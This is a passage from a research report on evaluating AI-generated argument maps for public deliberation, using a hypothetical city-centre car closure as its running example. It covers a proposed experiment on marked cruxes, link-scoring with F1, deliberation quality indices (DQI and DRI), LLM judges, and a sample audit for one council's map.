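| Recalling arguments | Not tested in these studies | No clear difference between chatbot and search engine |
| Stating the other side's view acceptably | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |
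| Deciding or forecasting better | Better error-checking in verbal puzzles and maths, worse decisions on visual puzzles, no test on forecasts | Better group decisions with facilitators in the hiring task |

### Can a map do harm?

The first danger is that readers trust a diagram because it looks well organised. In *Vis-CoT*, people reported more trust in the system when they could see and edit the graph, which is good only if the system is reliable. Xu and colleagues found that AI search summaries were more persuasive for readers who knew little about the topic or already trusted AI. Many residents who open a map of a local dispute will also know little about the topic.

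Diagrams helped people find mistakes in both verbal puzzles and maths, which is evidence against this worry. But those tasks contained all the facts needed to check the reasoning. A resident who reads that shops in similar cities kept their customers can see from the diagram where the claim belongs in the argument, but not whether it is true. Vink and colleagues therefore warn against treating a coherent structure as evidence of sound reasoning.

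Readers may also assume that the map is complete. None of these studies tested this directly by leaving an important argument off a map of a public dispute and checking whether readers noticed. *Graphionale* included some faulty reasoning with missing evidence, but its results combine this with other kinds of error. A missing constraint is easier to spot in a puzzle than a missing argument is in a public dispute, because the puzzle's question lists all the constraints. If nobody has mentioned the people who can't reach the clinic without driving, nothing on the map of the car closure would prompt a resident to think of them.

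A map can also make gaps easier to see. GroundWork puts each unstated assumption in its own box, and all ArgsBase users said its list of open questions encouraged them to reflect more deeply. Their ratings do not show that they found any gaps, but adding a list of open questions next to the map would take little effort.

The third danger is that people skip the thinking they would have done to build a map themselves. One of GroundWork's experts, a data analyst, said of organising documents by hand, "It is also my way of learning to understand those documents." Yu and colleagues cite Melumad and Yun's experiments on 10,462 people, in which those who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who searched the web. Students' largest gains in reasoning also came from courses in which they spent a semester building maps.

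However, people don't necessarily become passive when AI does the organising. Perspectra's users made more revisions than the chat users. In one published example, a participant pasted whole passages from the chat agents into a proposal, but wrote short notes of their own when using Perspectra. Both tools used AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have thought harder without it.

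Designers could leave more of the thinking to users. Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Sensemaking*, propose that participants write all the claims while agents ask questions and draw the graph. They have not yet tested whether people learn more this way. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) offers some evidence that the questioning helps. In that study, an AI asked people about their reasons before a group discussion. One participant who supported work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, realised that they didn't know how the policy would operate. People who had used the AI were also more likely to say they had looked up outside information, although the AI had suggested searching to those who asked it for facts.

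### An experiment on whether cruxes help

None of these studies compared a map that marks the cruxes with one that doesn't. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber and colleagues acknowledge that "a human study would be needed" to find out whether discovered cruxes help a person forecast better. Such a study could randomly assign people to four groups, all with access to the same source documents:

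| Group | What it receives besides the sources | What a comparison with the next row would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An argument map with three claims marked as cruxes | Whether marking cruxes helps |
| 2 | The same map with nothing marked | Whether the map's structure helps |
| 3 | A plain summary with the same claims and the same number of words | Whether a digest helps |
| 4 | Nothing | |

The questions should be forecasts about disputed outcomes that will be known within months. One might be whether shop sales will fall by more than 5% during a city's trial closure. A model would draw the map from the documents and find the cruxes by comparing rollouts. People who know the dispute would check the map and the cruxes before the experiment began.

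1. Participants give a forecast and list the arguments they already know.
2. All groups get 20 minutes with their materials, and the software records which sources they open.
3. The software removes the materials. Participants list every argument they can recall, including those they knew before, and write the best case for the side they disagree with.
4. They give a new forecast and, last of all, rate how much they liked the materials.
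5. People who hold each view read the cases written for it, mixed with some by people who really hold it. They say whether they would accept each one as a fair statement of their view, without knowing who wrote it.
6. A week later, participants list the arguments again, because the advantage of reading a map had mostly disappeared by then in the experiments with students.
7. Once events have settled the questions, the researchers compare the forecasts' Brier scores.

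The third step could also include simple comprehension questions like those in *AI-Voyager* (2026). Participants in that study explored a proposed law with a chatbot and then said what the law was about and who might be affected.

The researchers could test for harm by adding a false claim to some of the maps and summaries and leaving out a strong argument. Readers would be able to discover both changes by checking the sources. The researchers would then count how many people in each group noticed, and tell everyone about the changes afterwards. A fifth group could receive a map with three randomly chosen claims marked. If this group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from directing people's attention to a few claims rather than from identifying the right ones.

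The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level needs about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a small effect of 0.2, this gives 392 people per group, or 1,568 in the four main groups. An effect of 0.1 would require 1,568 per group. The effect could well be small. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either original or AI-simplified texts, and simplification raised the share of correct answers by only 3.9 percentage points. That study also shows that an experiment of this size is feasible.

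The experiment needs dozens of questions, though each person could answer just a few. If everyone forecast the same event, the marked cruxes would look helpful or harmful depending on how that event turned out, even with thousands of people. Suppose the cruxes move everyone's forecast from 0.5 to 0.6. The average Brier score would improve from 0.25 to 0.16 if the event happened and worsen to 0.36 if it didn't.

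Forecasts can't show whether cruxes help with disagreements about values. For those, the researchers could pair people who disagree about the closure and ask each person privately what would have to change for the two to agree. If cruxes help, pairs who saw them marked on the map should name the same point more often. To check that people weren't just repeating the map's label, the researchers would then ask each person whether changing their mind on that point would change their view of the closure.

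## How can the quality of a whole map be tested?

A large experiment could show whether AI-made maps help readers in general, but a council with one map and a vote coming up needs to know whether that map is sound. A map can fail in at least five ways, each of which needs its own test:

| A good map | How the car-closure map could fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| States claims as their sources did | A trader's "some shops may struggle at first" becomes "Shops will lose customers" | Compare each claim with the original words |
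| Links the claims correctly | The trade figures support the closure directly, and the claim about shops goes unanswered | Compare the links with ones that people draw |
| Covers the positions people hold | The objection about reaching the clinic is missing | Collect reasons from people the mapmaker never heard |
| Comes out much the same twice | The claim about shops vanishes when the transcripts are in a different order | Run the system again |
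| Seems fair to the people whose views it states | Shopkeepers think it makes them sound selfish | Ask them |

### Claims and their sources

Checking a claim against a single quotation is simple, but checking one that condenses several documents is harder, because a check that pools them may accept the claim if any one of them supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare each claim with each document separately. Suppose the claim is that shops in similar cities kept their customers, and three studies found that they did but a fourth found that they didn't. A pooled check would accept the claim, while separate checks would show that one of the four studies contradicts it. That study could then go on the map as an attack on the claim.

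With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 2,293 cases, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers also inspected 50 of its apparent errors and traced 28 to faulty labels in the test set. However, under one of their rules, a document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, which is too lenient for a map. The trader's remark might pass as support for "Shops will lose customers". A human reviewer should also ask whether the claim goes further than the quotation.

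### Scoring the links

To score a map's links, reviewers compare them with a reference map that people have drawn. Precision is the share of the map's links that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's links that the map found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Link | In the reference | In the machine's map |
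|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air supports the closure | Yes | Yes |
| The priority of health supports the closure | Yes | Yes |
| Lost customers attack the closure | Yes | Yes |
| Trade figures attack lost customers | Yes | No |
| Trade figures support the closure | No | Yes |
| Lost customers attack cleaner air | No | Yes |

Three of the machine's five links are right, so its precision is 60%. It found three of the four reference links, so its recall is 75%, and its F1 is 0.67.

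F1 gives every link the same weight, but the link missing from the machine's map was the only answer to the shopkeepers' objection. Under Dung's rules, the closure is accepted in the reference map and rejected in the machine's map, so reviewers should also check whether any mistake changes which claims are accepted. F1 also doesn't measure whether dependent premises, such as cleaner air and the priority of health, share one arrow as they should.

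Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, the arguments from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and from an online collection called DebatePedia. The models had to work out every link, with its direction and type. Average F1 depended on the length of the debate and on whether the prompt included examples of correctly linked debates:

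| Debate | Arguments | F1 without examples | Best F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Newer models may do better, although these models may have had the advantage of seeing the debates in training. A council can at least copy the easy part by putting a few well-linked maps in the prompt.

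In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had agents debate only the links that a model was unsure about. They used 2,407 pairs of claims from 80 student essays. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probability of a support link, an attack link or no link. If one answer's probability was above 70%, the system accepted it. Otherwise, two agents debated for two rounds, each arguing for one of the two most likely answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then decided, with instructions to choose "no link" if neither agent could point to good grounds in the text.

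| Method | Pairs debated | Average F1 for the three answers | F1 for attack links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's first estimate | 0% | 0.562 | 0.383 |
| Debate on uncertain pairs | 14% | 0.585 | 0.427 |
| Debate on every pair | 100% | 0.561 | 0.378 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0% | 0.578 | 0.412 |

Debating everything was no better than not debating at all. Selective debate scored highest, but only slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Only 42 pairs had an attack link, and Baba and Chudziak chose the 70% threshold using the same pairs that produced the final scores, which biases those scores in the method's favor. The list of uncertain links may be more useful to a council than the scores, since human reviewers could start with those links. They would still need to check a sample of the confident links, because those can also be wrong.

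All four methods did worst on attack links, and a map of a dispute depends on those.

### How far do people agree?

The quality of a reference map depends on the judgment of the people who draw it, and people often disagree about how to classify arguments. In Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), *Measuring Political Deliberation*, two of the researchers independently coded 56 speeches from a debate in the British House of Commons. They agreed 73% of the time on how fully a speech justified its proposals. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement.

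A machine that scores low against human coders may still label as well as they do. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu and Tian, 2026), three trained people and five AI systems labeled 2,560 messages from teachers, using 72 possible labels. The average overlap was 0.52 between two people's labels but only 0.30 between a person's and a machine's. Yet an expert who compared 855 pairs of answers without knowing who had produced them preferred the human's answer 51.5% of the time and the machine's 48.5%. The expert also judged that the human coders shared a bias on some labels. These are one expert's opinions, but they are a good reason to examine disagreements before counting them as machine errors.

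Neither task involved drawing links, so a council should measure how well reviewers agree on its own map. Two reviewers can link the same claims separately and calculate the F1 score of one set of links against the other. If the reviewers score 0.75 against each other, a machine that scores 0.72 against them is doing about as well as another reviewer would.

### Does a second run give the same map?

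To compare two runs, a reviewer matches the claims that mean the same thing and then counts the links the runs share. The Jaccard index, which Wan and colleagues used for retention, can measure this overlap by dividing the number of shared links by the number of distinct links across both runs. If one run produces 20 links, another produces 18, and they share 14, the overlap is 14/(20 + 18 − 14), or 58%.

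The council should shuffle the source material between runs. Sanayei and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rank arguments by strength and compared its ranking with one calculated from the links between the arguments. When they changed the order of the arguments but kept the links the same, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men*, using the prompt that had worked best on DebatePedia. They tested one older model on rankings instead of maps, but a mapping system could easily have the same weakness.

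A map that comes out the same on every run can still be wrong, since a model repeats even its mistakes at its least random setting. Differences between runs are more informative, because a link that appears in only two runs out of five is a good one for a person to check.

### Coverage and recognition

To test coverage, the council can ask people who weren't consulted for their reasons before showing them the map, then check whether the map includes those reasons. If it includes every reason given by 30 randomly chosen residents, the council can be about 95% confident that fewer than one resident in ten would give a reason it lacks. (With *n* people, the upper limit on that share is about 3/*n*.) Unlike the minority representation scores for summaries, this test doesn't rely on software to decide which opinions are unusual.

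Random selection can still miss a small group. If 2% of residents depend on a car to reach the clinic, a random sample of 30 has a 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, chance of including none of them. This is another reason to seek out the people most affected.

Jigsaw asked participants in We the People about the summary as a whole, but someone can approve of a summary without noticing that it misstates one of their reasons. A better test of whether shopkeepers recognize their views in a map would be to show them each claim attributed to shopkeepers and ask whether they accept it as a fair statement of their view.

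As in the proposed experiment on cruxes, some of the statements should come from people who hold the view. If shopkeepers accept 80% of one another's statements and 78% of the machine's, then 78% is a good result. It would be much worse if they accepted nearly all of one another's statements. The rate should be calculated separately for each group, because a high average can hide one group that rejects its part of the map. Even a high rate can't replace the check against sources, since people may accept a better argument than the one they made.

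### Two measures from research on deliberation

Political scientists have long tried to measure the quality of discussions. Their two best-known measures take in different things:

| | Discourse Quality Index (DQI) | Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A transcript | Surveys of the participants before and after |
| Puts out | Seven codes for each speech, which can form an overall score | One number for the group at each time |
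| High when | People justify proposals and treat others with respect | People's preferences fit their reasons in a consistent way across the group |

Steenbergen and colleagues based the DQI on Habermas's ideas. Coders score only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen. The categories cover interruptions, the level of justification, appeals to group interests or the common good, three kinds of respect, and attempts at compromise. The level of justification works like this:

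| Code | Justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "We should close the centre." |
| 1 | A reason, but no connection to the demand | "We should close the centre. The air is a disgrace." |
| 2 | One complete justification | "We should close the centre, because fewer cars will mean less exhaust." |
| 3 | At least two complete justifications | The same, "and buses will run on time once cars stop blocking them." |

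The two coders agreed on 91.5% of all their judgments, partly because the debate was easy to code. No speaker complained of an interruption or offered a compromise, so the coders had little to disagree about in two of the seven categories.

Several studies have used the DQI on AI-assisted discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* uses an adapted version as its main measure of people's group chats. *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index* (Okuhara and Ito, 2025) applied it to 60 sessions with Claude 3.5 and found no significant overall difference between facilitators with different personalities. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists both indices among the measures such studies use.

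Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, developed the DRI because polite, well-justified speeches don't show that people have taken one another's reasons into account. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements on the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policy options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate (ρ_C) and how closely their rankings do (ρ_P). Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives this formula for the group, where *n* is the number of pairs:

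DRI = 1 − (2/n) × the sum of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs

Suppose Ana, Ben and a commuter take the survey before and after a discussion, and only their rankings change:

| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ana and the commuter | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ben and the commuter | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

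The DRI rises from 1 − (2/3) × 1.2 = 0.2 to 1 − (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.8. Ana and Ben disagree as much as before, but the commuter, who shares most of Ana's reasons, now also prefers similar options. The index is therefore higher when people's reasons explain their disagreement, which is close to what an argument map is meant to show. Niemeyer and colleagues found that the DRI rose in 16 of 19 forums. In a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

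AI agents can score very differently on the two indices. Flechtner describes 1,980 runs in which groups of five agents, based on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, completed the survey twice, with a discussion in between in two thirds of the runs. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure based on the DQI, compared with 2.98 for people. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised the agents' DRI by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in human assemblies. The comparison is a little unfair, since the agents' figure subtracts the change without discussion and the human figure doesn't. The agents also began with about a third of the human groups' diversity of opinion, so they had fewer differences to work through.

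Neither index scores a map. The DQI could rate a transcript highly even if nobody in it mentioned the clinic. The DRI could help test a map's effect by surveying residents before and after they use it, but someone has to write the considerations that residents rate. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explores using AI to write them. If one model wrote both the map and the survey, the same argument could be missing from both.

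### Can a language model be the judge?

A model could run most of these checks in minutes, but how well models agree with people depends on what is being judged. In *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-luna judged whether short exchanges in Israeli parliamentary committees showed good or bad deliberation, and it matched human labels in 82% of 50 test cases. The researchers had already discarded the exchanges on which their human annotators disagreed, so the figure covers only the clearer cases.

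They also had six other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, score 100 transcripts using the DQI. Agreement between the models, again corrected for chance, averaged 0.40, but only 0.08 for the level of justification. Agreement may have been low partly because the models scored passages of up to 1,500 words, while the DQI was designed for single speeches. Models agreed much more (0.57 to 0.58) when they used scoring guides that another model had written from sample transcripts, especially on visible behaviour such as respect for procedure. But they agreed poorly on whether a reason connects to a claim, which is the important question for a map.

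Even strong agreement between models would be weak evidence that a map is complete. Suppose the mapmaker misses 20% of the arguments and a judge also misses 20%. If their gaps are unrelated, only 4% of the arguments are missed by both, but if their gaps are identical, the full 20% are. Different companies' models were similar in the newspaper debates, which suggests that their gaps may well overlap. Using a judge from another company may help, but the council can't assume that it will.

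Contested questions bring another risk. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 900 questions without a consensus, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models had three roles:

- As *answerers*, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
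- As *judges*, they either compared an answer on each side or scored each answer separately.
- As *judges of a debate*, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of a model and could declare a tie.

Models were usually most neutral when they answered questions themselves. All five took sides much more often when they compared two answers. When they scored the answers separately, they took sides more often on controversial questions but less often on ambiguous uses of language. Debate reduced neutrality on most kinds of question. A judge may pick a winner because one answer is better written, not because the judge is biased. But in the debates, each judge's share of ties stayed about the same whichever models were arguing, which suggests that the judge's own tendencies mattered more than the arguments.

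These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the finding is still a reason to word the judge's task carefully. A model asked which side of the car-closure map is stronger may bring in its own view of cars. It is safer to ask narrow questions, such as whether a claim goes further than its quotation, and to test the judge with planted mistakes. The judge shouldn't decide whether the map is complete or whether shopkeepers would recognise their own views in it.

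### A short audit for the car-closure map

Suppose the finished map has 40 claims. The numbers of reviewers and pass marks below are examples. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has not established thresholds for high and low quality, so the council would have to choose its own.

1. **Claims.** Two reviewers compare all 40 claims with their sources. An organiser secretly alters five other claims and adds them to the reviewers' copy. *Pass:* the reviewers catch at least four of the five and both accept at least 38 of the 40.
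2. **Links.** Three other reviewers separately link the same 15 claims without seeing the map. *Pass:* the map's average F1 against the reviewers is at most 0.05 below their average F1 against one another, and no mistake changes which claims stand.
3. **Coverage.** Thirty random residents and ten people whom the closure would affect most give their reasons before seeing the map. *Pass:* the map already includes every reason. If it doesn't, the council adds the missing ones and asks a new group.
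4. **Stability.** The system makes the map five times, with the material in a different order each time. *Pass:* the links in any two maps overlap by at least 70% on average, and the same claims stand in all five.
5. **Recognition.** Ten people from each of four groups, such as residents, shopkeepers, commuters and disabled drivers, judge the claims attributed to their group. *Pass:* at least eight in every group accept them as fair.

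The map should have to pass every test, because averaging the scores would let accurate quotations make up for a missing group. The audit needs five reviewers and 80 members of the public, which is enough to catch serious failures but not to measure quality precisely. For example, if eight out of ten shopkeepers accept their part of the map, the true rate among all the city's shopkeepers could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.
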